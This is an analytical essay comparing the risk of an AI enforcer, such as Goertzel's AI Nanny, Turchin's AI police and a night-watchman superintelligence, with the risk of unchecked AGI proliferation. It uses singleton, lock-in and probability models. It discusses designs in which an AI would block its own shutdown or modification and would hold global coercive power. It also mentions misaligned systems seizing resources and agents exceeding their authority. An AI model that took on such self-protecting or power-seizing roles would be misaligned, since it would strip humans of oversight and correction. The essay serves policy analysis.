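# Comparing the risk of an AI enforcer with the risk of unchecked AGI proliferation

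## The two dangers and where the choice between them comes from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people do. Some writers on AI risk expect that many companies, states and eventually small groups will be able to build such systems, and that one of them will eventually cause a catastrophe by doing so. One remedy they discuss is an *enforcer*, an AI system with the authority and the means to detect dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world and stop them by force. But an enforcer that went wrong could itself cause a catastrophe, and one that worked perfectly would give whoever controlled it power over everyone else. In its simplest form, the choice is between an unprecedented concentration of power and *unchecked proliferation*, in which the ability to build or run AGI spreads to more and more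 actors and nobody can stop a dangerous project. Those who lean towards the enforcer generally see it as the lesser evil.

### The terms of the choice

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, distinguish AGI, which would perform at or above the human level across a wide variety of domains, including ones new to it, from "narrow" systems, which match people only in particular domains such as chess. A *superintelligence* far surpasses the best human minds in nearly all domains, and it might follow soon after AGI. They describe several ways in which AGIs could quickly become far more numerous or more intelligent: a conceptual breakthrough might let them run on much less hardware, or the AGIs might design faster hardware or improve their own software. Even an AGI that cost a fortune to develop would be cheap to copy, which is one reason people worry about proliferation.

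An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues goals that its makers did not intend. Such a system can be dangerous without being hostile. Gaining resources and staying in operation help with almost any goal, so a capable system that is indifferent to human survival has reason to do both at people's expense. Misalignment is a large part of the danger of proliferation, because each additional developer might get the goals wrong, and it is also the most obvious way an enforcer could fail.

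The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, used the word *singleton* for a world with only one independent agent at its highest level of organisation. A democratic world government would qualify, and so would a friendly superintelligence with many kinds of independent groups living beneath it. An enforcer able to stop every AI project on Earth would come close to being a singleton, since it would overrule any state on that one matter. *Singleton* is a neutral term, while *lock-in* usually implies a judgement. Lock-in means a state of the world that sustains itself so well that later people cannot change it. A singleton could avoid lock-in, because it might have a constitution that lets people amend or dissolve it. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether an enforcer would bring lock-in.

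### The argument for a lesser evil

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel gave an early and unusually frank version of the argument in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), and returned to it in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2012. He was concerned about the *singularity*, the supposed point at which self-improving technology outruns human understanding and control, and he proposed delaying it. A mildly superhuman "AI nanny", with access to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots, would hold back dangerous technology for a fixed period while people worked out what kind of singularity they wanted, and would then hand over control. Goertzel suggested 200 years but admitted that the number was arbitrary.

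Five premises support the proposal:

1. Nobody can practicably halt the exponential advance of technology.
2. As technology advances, individuals and groups can do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
3. People become less and less able to monitor technology worldwide and to head off disasters.
4. An AI Nanny is a significantly easier technical problem than an AI that would reliably bring about a good singularity.
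5. A permanent or very long restraint on new technology is undesirable.

Goertzel calls the fifth premise normative and the other four likely but uncertain. The first three are an argument for some kind of worldwide restraint. The fourth is his reason for building this machine instead of waiting for a better one, and the fifth is his reason for making it temporary.

Goertzel reached this position largely by ruling out the alternatives. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had proposed giving up only selected, dangerous lines of research, but Goertzel doubted that regulators could keep pace with the technology. To those who wanted a much broader renunciation, he replied that if the United States stopped work on AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology, China and Russia would probably see an opportunity rather than follow its example. Another alternative was to build a superintelligence with guaranteed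 good values, but nobody had any idea how to do that.

Goertzel compares the Nanny with government, which he says people did not need in the Stone Age but need now that they have modern weapons. He grants that the idea is odious and says he dislikes it himself, but he considers government odious too and asks critics for a realistic alternative that is less so. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people have been able to flee, resist and replace governments, and a system in control of the whole planet's cameras and robots could prevent all three. Goertzel's only answer to the worry that somebody might notice a fatal flaw after switching the Nanny on is "Oops." He also concedes that the builders might install a secret override, and hopes that an open, international and democratic project would make that less likely.

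The fourth premise has drawn the most damaging criticism. According to an entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this debate took place, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building a superintelligence with good values. If they are right, building the Nanny first saves little work, and a world that cannot yet build a superintelligence safely cannot build a Nanny safely either.

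In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom puts the underlying worry in a general form that does not depend on AI. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put balls back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has so far avoided a black one by luck rather than care. His main illustration is an alternative history in which physicists of the 1930s discover that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough for a nuclear explosion. Real bombs need kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. With "easy nukes", secrecy would have failed because others would have rediscovered the method, and plausibly hundreds of the people able to destroy a city would have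 done so.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point yield capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition is his name for the present world order, which has three features. First, states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit acts that almost everybody condemns. Second, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Third, human motives vary widely. Many actors look after their own interests, but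 a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them greatly. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

AGI could fit this scheme in two ways. If it were cheap and destructive, it would resemble easy nukes, because a few people with terrible aims could cause a disaster. But disaster could also come earlier, from ordinary motives. Bostrom's example is a race to superintelligence, in which the leading developer may have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to somebody more reckless.

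He considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe and finds little promise in two of them. Stopping technology altogether is hardly realistic, and permanent stagnation would in his view be an existential catastrophe. Changing human motives would not help much either. Halving the number of would-be destroyers, he suggests, might cut the risk from technologies like easy nukes by only 5 or 10 per cent, because it is so uncertain how powerful such a technology would be. Suppose it is about as likely to let one person kill a million people as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. In most of those cases there would be either far too few attackers to devastate civilisation or far more than enough, so halving their number would make a difference only in the narrow range in between.

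That leaves preventive policing and global governance. For the first, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI software classifies what each wearer is doing and alerts officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about 140 dollars per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output to cover everyone. But domestic policing does not restrain states themselves, and a single state that refused to police its citizens could allow a catastrophe, so a global authority is also needed. The hypothesis does not require this authority to be legitimate. One superpower could fill the role if it were dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone in an emergency. An AI enforcer would combine the two capacities for a single technology, AGI, by finding dangerous projects and overruling the states that sheltered them.

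Bostrom acknowledges that such powers could do serious harm. They could protect despots from rebellion. An intolerant majority could use total surveillance to impose its views on every part of life, and people who believed that everything they said was on record might become guarded and conventional. A world government would be a single point of failure. If a sufficiently pernicious ideology or interest group captured it, political progress might end, because the incumbents might never allow an experiment that revealed a better way. In a note, he imagines rulers whose AI police force can suppress any resistance, so that they no longer need to fear revolt if they kill large parts of their own populations, although he expects that such secure and wealthy rulers would often have less motive to do it. He also lists benefits, including less crime, fewer wars and lower military spending. The paper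 "offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments". He claims only to have found one additional reason in favour of such powers, its strength roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. Anyone who has to choose between an enforcer and unchecked proliferation must still judge the overall balance.

Bostrom was writing about capacities that take many years to build. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022), one of the first people to work on AI alignment, argues that the first developers of AGI would have only a short time to act. GPUs, the specialised chips that AI runs on, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms, so weaker and weaker actors become able to build AGI. He estimates that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If all the big developers held back together,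 they would only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely everywhere. A careful developer who builds something weak and safe doesn't solve the problem either, because somebody else will build something stronger. He concludes that while only one or a few actors have AGI, they must use it for a *pivotal act*, a single action large enough to prevent everyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. His example is burning all the GPUs, which he says he does not advocate but offers as a mild overestimate of the power required.

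A pivotal act is a single action, while a Nanny would supervise for two centuries, but the difference is smaller than it sounds. People who lost their chips could manufacture more and try again, so a pivotal act with lasting effect would also need something much like a standing enforcer to stop them.

Yudkowsky holds that no weak pivotal act exists, meaning that any AI able to stop all its makers' rivals is also able to kill everybody, and is safe only if its makers have aligned it correctly. In his view, they must do so on the first attempt at a dangerous level of capability, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. This is the opposite of Goertzel's fourth premise. Yudkowsky therefore argues in the same essay both that someone must act and that the attempt would probably be fatal with present methods. He would still accept an AGI that performed a pivotal task with a less than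 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. Accepting that risk makes sense only because he regards the alternative as close to certain death for everyone. A reader who puts the danger of proliferation at a few per cent has no reason to accept a risk anywhere near that high.

### Tyranny as a catastrophe of the same rank

The opposing view is older than the AI Nanny. Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk includes any outcome that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life *or* permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The second clause covers disasters that leave people alive, and his list includes a "repressive totalitarian global regime". He describes a stable, intolerant world government that realises only a very small part of the good that was possible. He suggests it could arise if a small group controlled the first superintelligence and selected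 its goals. Elsewhere in the paper, he imagines a fundamentalist movement that dominates the world and uses advanced surveillance or mind control to secure its government against insurrection. The paper therefore describes both capture and lock-in, though it doesn't use those terms.

This scheme distinguishes permanent disasters from those humanity can recover from. Bostrom writes that a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade would be extremely horrible, but humanity could eventually recover from it. The same regime would meet the definition if it never ended. An enforcer with a reliable end date, such as Goertzel wanted, is therefore a much smaller danger than one without. A good deal depends on whether anyone could make such a powerful system keep to that date.

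The same paper also defends using force against proliferation. Bostrom supposes that a laboratory has built a machine able to assemble almost any structure atom by atom, that designs for self-replicating devices which could destroy the biosphere are already on the Internet, and that other laboratories will soon catch up. If some states refuse regulation and persuasion fails, he argues, a coalition should compel them, by a pre-emptive strike if necessary. He holds that developing such a technology without adequate regulation would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. The intervention should go no further than its aim requires, and the coalition might owe compensation to the people of the offending country, most of whom would bear no blame. This limited intervention by states falls short of a permanent machine police, but Bostrom still defends it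 as the lesser evil, even though he classes global tyranny with extinction earlier in the paper.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) that new technology could make totalitarian rule stable, and that a world government created to avert other catastrophes would make such rule more likely. The pairing has since become conventional. *Existential risk*, an Alignment Forum entry by Bloom, Pace and colleagues, gives human extinction and permanent global totalitarianism as its two examples. Neither side can therefore win the argument by pointing out that the danger it fears is existential. The two dangers may still differ greatly in how likely they are, how bad they would be for those who lived through them, and how likely it is that anyone could later undo them.

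### The choice in late 2026

No AI system has the authority or the means to find and stop AI projects across the world. Goertzel's Nanny is still a sketch, though he guessed in 2011 that a determined effort could produce one in a couple of decades, or by about 2031. Proliferation has come much closer, with several companies openly trying to build AGI. The heads of some of them now say the industry ought to pace its own progress. If an enforcer takes many years to build, as Bostrom expects of his surveillance scheme, people have to decide whether to support or oppose one before it exists and before they know how dangerous proliferation is.

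## Stating exactly which enforcer and which unchecked world are compared

Nobody has built an AI enforcer, so anyone comparing one with a world of unchecked AGI has to imagine both. Two people who agree about how AI works can still reach opposite conclusions if one pictures a machine that blocks a few reckless projects and the other pictures a government's secret police. It therefore helps to write down what the enforcer and the unchecked world would be like before estimating the risk of either.

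### The choices that define an enforcer

An enforcer needs a rule about what it forbids. There are reasons for a ban on dangerous AI to cover more than the systems that could cause a catastrophe directly. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, counts a system as "catastrophically dangerous" if it could do catastrophic harm directly, substantially help somebody develop a system that would, or be modified to do either. An enforcer applying this definition would have to police AI tools used in AI research and any published model that users might retrain.

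The rule might also cover hardware. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes letting AI chips continue to exist under verification. It acknowledges that a country that broke the agreement might then build a superintelligence quickly, whereas a country starting without chips or a supply chain might need a decade or more. Likewise, an enforcer that allows the chips would restrict people less but have to monitor more and act faster.

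The amount of surveillance an enforcer needs will change over time. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that any capacity sufficient to violate an agreement must be under a control regime. It divides the work into three tasks: keeping people from acquiring resources outside the regime, detecting capacity already outside it, and preventing capacity inside it from escaping. As dangerous capabilities come to need less computation, more actors can cheat, and each policy eventually reaches an "enforcement breaking point" at which it no longer works. An enforcer that can do its job today by watching large data centres might later have to look inside offices and homes, so a description of its surveillance needs to include a date.

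An AI system could also monitor research and leave enforcement to people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses how governments could discover forbidden research through inspectors, whistleblowers, automated code reviews and sting operations. A system that only reported its findings would not strictly be an enforcer, since it could not stop anything by itself. For systems that do act, *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) adopts a distinction between proactive and reactive AI. A proactive system prevents others from creating AI at all, if necessary by pre-emptive war, while a reactive one lets other systems appear and limits the danger they pose. The paper points out that if an American AI shut down a Chinese project, international law might treat this as an act of war, and that even a plan to build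 a proactive system could provoke a nuclear strike.

The next choice is who commands the enforcer, which could be one state, a coalition, a company, or nobody once it is running. It also matters whether the commander alone may build AGI, because an enforcer that stops everyone, including its commander, concentrates less power than one that protects its commander's monopoly. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) considers putting all transformative AI development into a single global project with the authority to prevent competitors, and warns that this might be worse than the problem it is meant to solve. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a global project could become powerful compared with any state that joined it.

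A full description also says whether the enforcer may improve itself, who can amend or retire it, and by what procedure. An enforcer barred from improving itself is easier to understand, but technology may advance beyond its ability to police it. Whether so powerful a machine would comply with being amended or retired is a separate question.

### Three designs

Goertzel's AI Nanny is the best-known design. Alexey Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* describes a less intelligent alternative called "AI police". In 2025 an alignment researcher proposed a third in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). The three designs differ on all of these choices.

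| | AI Nanny | AI police | Night watchman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids | Any technology that threatens its ability to carry out its goals | Unauthorised AI research, plus other global dangers such as biological ones | Invasions, large-scale bioterrorism, rival superintelligences not aligned to it |
| Observes | Everything it can, online and in the physical world | Every research centre capable of the forbidden work | As little as keeping the peace allows |
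| Acts | Directly, through robots, factories and vehicles | As an intelligence agency does, but with no blind spots | Warns first, then destroys weapons without injuring people |
| Commander | None; its goals are preset | Probably a nuclear superpower | None; it follows rules that the major powers agree on |
| Self-improvement | Strongly inhibited | None | Part of its job |
| Ending | Hands over within 200 years | No procedure given | Consensus of the major powers |

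The Nanny has the broadest remit. Besides holding back dangerous technology, it would help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, which makes it more like a government than a police force. It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. Goertzel's first main restraint is a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. This depends on the machine's forecast of public opinion and gives minorities little protection. The second is a requirement to stay open to suggestions that it is misreading its own goals, but Goertzel admits that the machine might misread this requirement too.

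At the end of its term, Goertzel's Nanny would cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI, not back to people. The end date is also not firm. If nobody had solved the hard problems by then, Goertzel suggests launching the Nanny again for another couple of centuries. The abstract of his 2012 article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows for a version that would delay the singularity "eternally", so anyone who calls the Nanny temporary has to specify which version they mean.

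Turchin shares Muehlhauser and Salamon's doubts about a superintelligent Nanny. His police would therefore consist of narrow AI, which relies on large amounts of data and other resources instead of general intelligence. Software would look for early signs of forbidden research. He cites New Orleans, where a tool from the data-analysis company Palantir picked out potential criminals from their social network activity so that police could monitor them more closely. Turchin and colleagues place a network of narrow AIs third on a scale of four kinds of Nanny, above a simple surveillance system with little intelligence and a data-driven AI built by a large international project, and below Goertzel's superhuman version.

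The machine in Turchin's plan is fairly modest, but the plan requires a nuclear superpower to take over the world. The superpower, most likely acting through an intelligence agency, first uses narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage over every other state, for instance by learning where an enemy keeps its nuclear weapons and how to disable them. Turchin thinks this advantage might last no more than a year. After taking over, the superpower installs the police and either bans advanced AI research or lets it proceed slowly. Turchin describes this as the logical course for a hypothetical rational agent but does not recommend it, and writes that "there is nothing good about such a plan". A state that overestimated its lead could start a world war. If it won, it might become totalitarian, or turn into a "mafia state" whose officials used the system for their own profit. He also fears that the system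 would watch everyone except the people who run it, and wonders whether a decentralised version could avoid this.

Turchin would much prefer a United Nations committee for the prevention of global risks, but he says it would still need AI police. The same software would then be under a different commander and could be installed without a war, so a description of the enforcer has to include how it comes to power.

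The night watchman is named after a term in political theory, popularised by the philosopher Robert Nozick, for a state that only protects people from violence and theft and keeps its monopoly on force. The 2025 proposal applies this idea to relations between countries. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed, and would destroy Russia's weapons only if Russia went ahead. National governments would still handle ordinary crime. The watchman would either block the training of comparably powerful AI systems or audit them, and it would keep improving itself so that it could safely permit more powerful AI over time. It would also prevent anyone from shutting it down or changing its aims, except through procedures fixed in advance.

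The major powers would first agree on a written specification, then inspect the enforcer's training closely enough to be confident that nobody had added a backdoor. A panel of people or AI systems might settle ambiguities later. Changing or retiring the enforcer would require a consensus of the major powers. The rules would not name those powers, because the United States and China may not matter as much in a century. Requiring consensus gives every major power a veto, so one state that benefited from the arrangement could keep it going indefinitely.

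The design is less minimal than its name implies, because the watchman would also prevent premature claims to outer space, authoritarian rule entrenched by AI, and underhanded negotiating tactics such as extortion. In one variant, a Chinese watchman oversees the United States and its allies while an American one oversees everyone else. In another, separate AI systems choose an action, check that it is within the watchman's powers, and carry it out. A third relies on diplomacy alone. Each version is a different enforcer with different risks, so evidence about one may not apply to the others.

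### Objections to the night watchman

Commenters on the proposal objected that "keeping the peace" has no clear meaning. One asked whether the watchman would intervene, or let other countries do so, if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people, or if a state began to massacre a regional ethnic group and the group tried to secede. The proposal already discusses the Taiwan problem and includes the possibility that the founding powers would have to write in explicit exceptions. But every exception settles a political dispute in advance, and the watchman would then enforce the settlement with overwhelming force. A panel of interpreters only shifts the problem to whoever appoints the panel, a choice the proposal leaves to future compromise.

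Another commenter asked how states would bargain once war was impossible. Negotiators judge an offer by what will happen if the talks fail, and the last resort at present is war. If the watchman rules war out, negotiators need another default. On Earth that might be the existing distribution of property, but nobody owns the resources of space, so there is no obvious default there. A major power that expected to do badly under the new default might refuse to let anyone build the watchman at all. This objection is serious because the proposal's main attraction is that it leaves the big questions for wiser people to decide later. If the founders have to choose the default, they decide part of those questions themselves, and their choice will affect every later negotiation.

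A further objection was that the proposal bans too many things at once. Leaders who would accept a ban on rogue superintelligence might still refuse to give up hard bargaining, or invasion as a last resort. Another reader preferred a "guardian" that would police only powerful AI and self-replicating weapons. This narrower version would avoid most of the disputes about aggression, but it would leave states free to fight ordinary wars.

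The commenters also disagreed about surveillance. One argued that an AI inspector could search more widely than a human one without threatening privacy, because its operators could wipe its memory of everything except its report on the forbidden weapons. Another replied that people would have no reason to trust a promise to wipe it, and that once the searches became normal, governments would be tempted to use them for other purposes. An enforcer's description should therefore state what it can see and who can read its data.

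### Three unchecked worlds

"Unchecked proliferation" is just as vague as "enforcer". At least three different worlds fit the description.

The first is a race among a few laboratories, of the kind Bostrom describes. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* treats it as already under way, among developers who wish they could slow down, or say they do. The builders are few and easy to find, and the main danger is haste. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen, a proponent of a slowdown, who calls the current course a "really scary status quo" and would like to spread over a decade or so what might otherwise happen in one year. Somebody could also win the race and dominate everyone else, so tyranny is a danger here as well as under an enforcer.

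The second is wide diffusion, in which a very large number of people can run or build AGI. This could happen through *open weights*, when a developer publishes the numbers that make up a trained model so that anyone can run and modify it, or because someone steals those numbers. It could also happen through the falling costs that worry Yudkowsky. According to an opinion piece in the online magazine Persuasion, people can monitor AI projects now because they are so large, but the projects might become too small to monitor within a few years. In this world, one group is less likely to dominate the rest, at least at first, but a few people with terrible aims pose a far greater danger.

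The number of actors can change the result of the comparison even if everything else stays the same. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* concludes that people could survive, though not indefinitely, in a world with a handful of superintelligences controlled by different governments. On that view, a race among a few states might be tolerable for some years, while wide proliferation might not be tolerable at all.

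The third is the existing patchwork of national laws, export controls on advanced chips, and companies' voluntary safety commitments. A government can halt a dangerous project on its own territory, but nobody can do so everywhere. The race is taking place within this patchwork, so a writer who describes only the race in effect assumes that the laws and commitments make no difference. It would also be a mistake to assume that today's rules will stay the same for fifty years, since governments might tighten them after an accident and companies might abandon their promises under commercial pressure. Turchin and colleagues suggest that if a computer virus based on narrow AI devastated infrastructure, most countries might even give up their sovereignty to the United Nations to create a Nanny.

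One of these worlds can also turn into another. For example, a race among a few laboratories can quickly become wide diffusion if someone steals the weights of a leading model.

### How mismatched options decide the verdict

People can rig the comparison, often without meaning to, by setting the best version of one option against the worst version of the other.

Comparing Goertzel's Nanny exactly as he lists it with the worst dangers of unchecked AGI unfairly favours the Nanny. His Nanny respects the majority, listens to criticism and gives up power on time. One danger in the same article is that a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young people with scientific training join terrorists who want to bring down civilisation. The Nanny looks far safer here because the comparison assumes its good behaviour and sets it against wide diffusion at close to its worst. Goertzel himself calls his sketch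 "highly simplified and idealized" and says that a real Nanny might lack some of these features. A fairer comparison would allow for that and would also count the defenders in the unchecked world, such as the police and the many people who would use their own AI systems against the terrorists. If the Nanny comes from unusually close cooperation between the great powers, the comparison should assume the same cooperation in the alternative, because governments able to agree on a Nanny could probably agree on stricter rules for laboratories.

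It is just as easy to make the reverse error and compare a disastrous version of Turchin's police with a peaceful version of the patchwork. In the first, an intelligence agency misjudges its lead, blunders into a world war, wins it, and leaves corrupt officials in charge of a global surveillance system. In the second, a few careful companies keep their promises and regulators catch the worst mistakes. The patchwork is clearly better in this comparison, but Turchin proposes such a grim plan only because he assumes that nobody can create a safe self-improving superintelligence. If that is true, even careful companies will eventually build one that nobody controls, unless something stops them. A critic who rejects the assumption has to reject it for both worlds, and the enforcer worth considering is then no longer such a desperate measure. A description of concentrated power also doesn't prove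 that it would end in disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe or permanent disempowerment from such concentration has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

A subtler mismatch is possible with the night-watchman proposal, which assumes that developers have largely worked out how to align AI. The matching unchecked world is therefore one in which everyone's AI does what its owner wants, and the remaining dangers are war, bioterrorism and seizures of power. Comparing the watchman with the world Yudkowsky expects, where a misaligned AGI kills everyone, assumes that alignment has been solved only for the enforcer.

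The choice of which versions to compare can decide which option looks safer. Suppose, using invented figures, that an enforcer has a 5 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe if it works as planned and a 40 per cent chance if it does not. Suppose the unchecked world also has a 5 per cent chance if diffusion is slow and institutions respond well, and a 40 per cent chance otherwise. Comparing the good enforcer with the bad unchecked world makes the enforcer look safer by 35 percentage points, while comparing the bad enforcer with the good unchecked world makes proliferation look safer by the same amount. If the good and bad versions of each option are equally likely, both options carry a risk of 22.5 per cent.

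The dates compared also have to match. If an enforcer would take twenty years to build, the world will be unchecked for those years even if everybody agrees to build it. Both options include the risk during that time, so it should not be counted as risk that an enforcer would remove.

### A specification to fill in

A reader can use the following form to set up a comparison, or to check what somebody else's argument has left out.

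1. The enforcer forbids ____ and permits ____.
2. It observes ____ now and would need to observe ____ by the year ____; the people who can read its data are ____.
3. When it finds a violation, it (reports to ____ / blocks the project / uses force against ____).
4. It comes to power through ____. Its commander is ____, who (may / may not) build AGI.
5. It (may / may not) improve itself. ____ can amend or retire it by ____.
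6. Without the enforcer, about ____ actors can build or run AGI at first and about ____ later; the laws and commitments that still restrain them are ____.
7. Both options cover the years from ____ to ____, and the enforcer starts work in ____.
8. Under both options, developers (can / cannot) reliably align AI, and the great powers (can / cannot) cooperate on ____.
9. The good and bad versions of the enforcer have probabilities of ____ and ____; those of the unchecked world have probabilities of ____ and ____.

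## Estimating the risk of unchecked proliferation

For a given unchecked world and period, there are two probabilities to estimate: *u*, that the world ends in extinction or a takeover by AI, and *t*, that it ends in a global tyranny run by people. Neither includes disasters from which humanity recovers, even those that kill millions. Published estimates of "catastrophic" risk usually include such disasters, so they can be far higher than *u*.

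### The routes to disaster

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists four dangers: loss of control over AI, misuse by malicious or careless people, war between great powers, and authoritarian lock-in. Lock-in belongs to t and the others to u. In a "light-touch" world much like today's, Barnett and Scher rate loss of control and misuse as high risks, and war and lock-in as medium ones. In a world where the United States government races to gain control of AI development everywhere, they rate misuse low, but war and lock-in high. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI, and the ratings are their own judgement. The pattern is still plausible, since a government that keeps AI away from terrorists also gives its rivals more to fear. If so, u and t vary from one unchecked world to another.

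Adding the risks from each route can overstate the total, because it counts a future twice if two of the disasters happen in it. Suppose, with invented figures, that loss of control has a 10 per cent chance of ending in extinction or takeover, misuse 4 per cent and war 2 per cent. The sum is 16 per cent. If the three are independent, the total is 15.3 per cent. If misuse and war end in extinction or takeover only in futures where loss of control does too, it is 10 per cent. The total must therefore lie between the largest figure and the sum. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, warn of this kind of double counting, because the spread of AI drives several of the dangers at once. They also warn that the dangers can reinforce one another, so estimating each in isolation may make the total too low.

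An unchecked race can also end with one winner ruling everyone else, so t is not zero. A company or government with a large enough lead could disarm its rivals and then refuse to give up power. AI might also remove some of the usual obstacles to tyranny. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) discusses the argument that rulers today depend on other people's labour and consent, so people can resist by striking or voting. Rulers with enough capable machines would depend on them much less. But *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) summarises AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that breakthroughs spread too quickly through the industry for anyone to keep a decisive advantage. If he is right, proliferation lowers t.

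### One failure among many developers

The number of developers matters because small risks add up. Suppose that *n* developers each build a superintelligence, and that each has a probability *p* of building a misaligned one that kills everybody or takes over. Each developer avoids this with probability 1 − p. If their outcomes are independent, the probability that all of them avoid it is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one of them causes the catastrophe is therefore:

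1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 3 per cent, the total risk is 26 per cent with ten developers and 95 per cent with a hundred. It passes 50 per cent at 23 developers. To keep the total below 10 per cent with a hundred developers, each would have to keep its own risk to about 0.1 per cent.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the developers' risks are independent. Suppose instead that every developer uses the same training method, and that there is a 3 per cent chance the method always produces a misaligned superintelligence and a 97 per cent chance it always works. Each developer still has a 3 per cent risk, but they all succeed or fail together, so the total risk is 3 per cent whether there are ten developers or a hundred.

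The risk is probably partly shared between developers and partly independent. Let *s* be the probability of a failure that all developers share, and *q* the probability that a developer fails for reasons of its own. The probability that at least one of *n* developers fails is then 1 − (1 − s)(1 − q)^n. The table keeps each developer's overall risk at 3 per cent and varies only how much of it comes from the shared cause.

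| Part of each developer's 3% risk that comes from a shared cause | Total risk, 10 developers | Total risk, 100 developers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 95% |
| Half | 16% | 79% |
| Nine-tenths | 6% | 29% |
| All | 3% | 3% |

Many developers together are dangerous even if only a small part of each one's risk is independent of the others. If nine-tenths of each developer's risk comes from a shared cause, a hundred developers still pose almost ten times the risk of one.

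Uncertainty about p itself has a similar effect. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, so that nobody fails, or hard, so that each developer has a 6 per cent risk. A single developer's risk is again 3 per cent. With ten developers, the total risk is 23 per cent. With a hundred, it is almost 50 per cent, but it can never exceed 50 per cent because there is an even chance that alignment is easy and everyone succeeds. Putting a best guess for p into the formula therefore overestimates the total risk when the uncertainty is about how hard alignment is for everybody.

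Real developers read the same papers, hire one another's staff and train on much of the same data. If a hundred groups each modify a copy of one open-weight model, a hidden flaw in the original could affect all of them. But developers also differ in how much they spend on safety, how well they guard their systems and how rushed they are, which makes their failures more independent.

Developers are also unlikely to be equally dangerous. Nine careful developers with a risk of 1 per cent each and one reckless developer with a risk of 20 per cent create a total risk of 27 per cent, about the same as ten developers at 3 per cent each. But stopping the reckless developer would cut the total to less than 9 per cent, whereas stopping one of the ten equal developers would reduce it only slightly. If all the risk comes from a shared cause, stopping all but one developer would not reduce it, because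 the remaining developer would still carry the full risk.

The formula also assumes that developers do not affect one another. A failure that people survived might lower p for later developers by teaching everyone to be more careful, while competition might raise it. The first developer to build an aligned superintelligence could use it to protect others, or to stop them, and n would then never reach a hundred. Finally, p has to be the chance that a developer's system causes the catastrophe with everyone else's systems and defences in place. That is smaller than the chance that the system is misaligned, since AI agents have already exceeded their authority without causing a catastrophe.

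### How quickly AI spreads

The value of n depends on how soon others can match the leading developers. In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models of any kind. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap at four to eight months that December. Both estimates concern general ability, and the gap may be wider for a particular dangerous skill. It could also widen if companies stopped publishing their models' weights, either by choice or because governments made them stop.

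The cost of reaching any given level of ability has been falling as well. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to match a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a training run that costs 100 million dollars today would cost about 12.5 million in two years, even if chips became no cheaper. Leading the field is not necessarily getting cheaper, because the leaders use better methods to build larger models. The number of developers at the frontier could stay small while many people acquired what the frontier had offered a year or two earlier.

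If only a superintelligence can take over the world, the risk of takeover depends on how many developers can build one, and weaker models do not add to it. The risk of misuse depends on how many people can get a capable enough model that will answer their questions, because someone who wants to make a biological weapon can use a copy of a model that others built. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt needed only a few hundred dollars to retrain an open model so that it gave far more help with pandemic agents. Safeguards inside a model offer little protection once people can download and alter it.

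### From access to mass destruction

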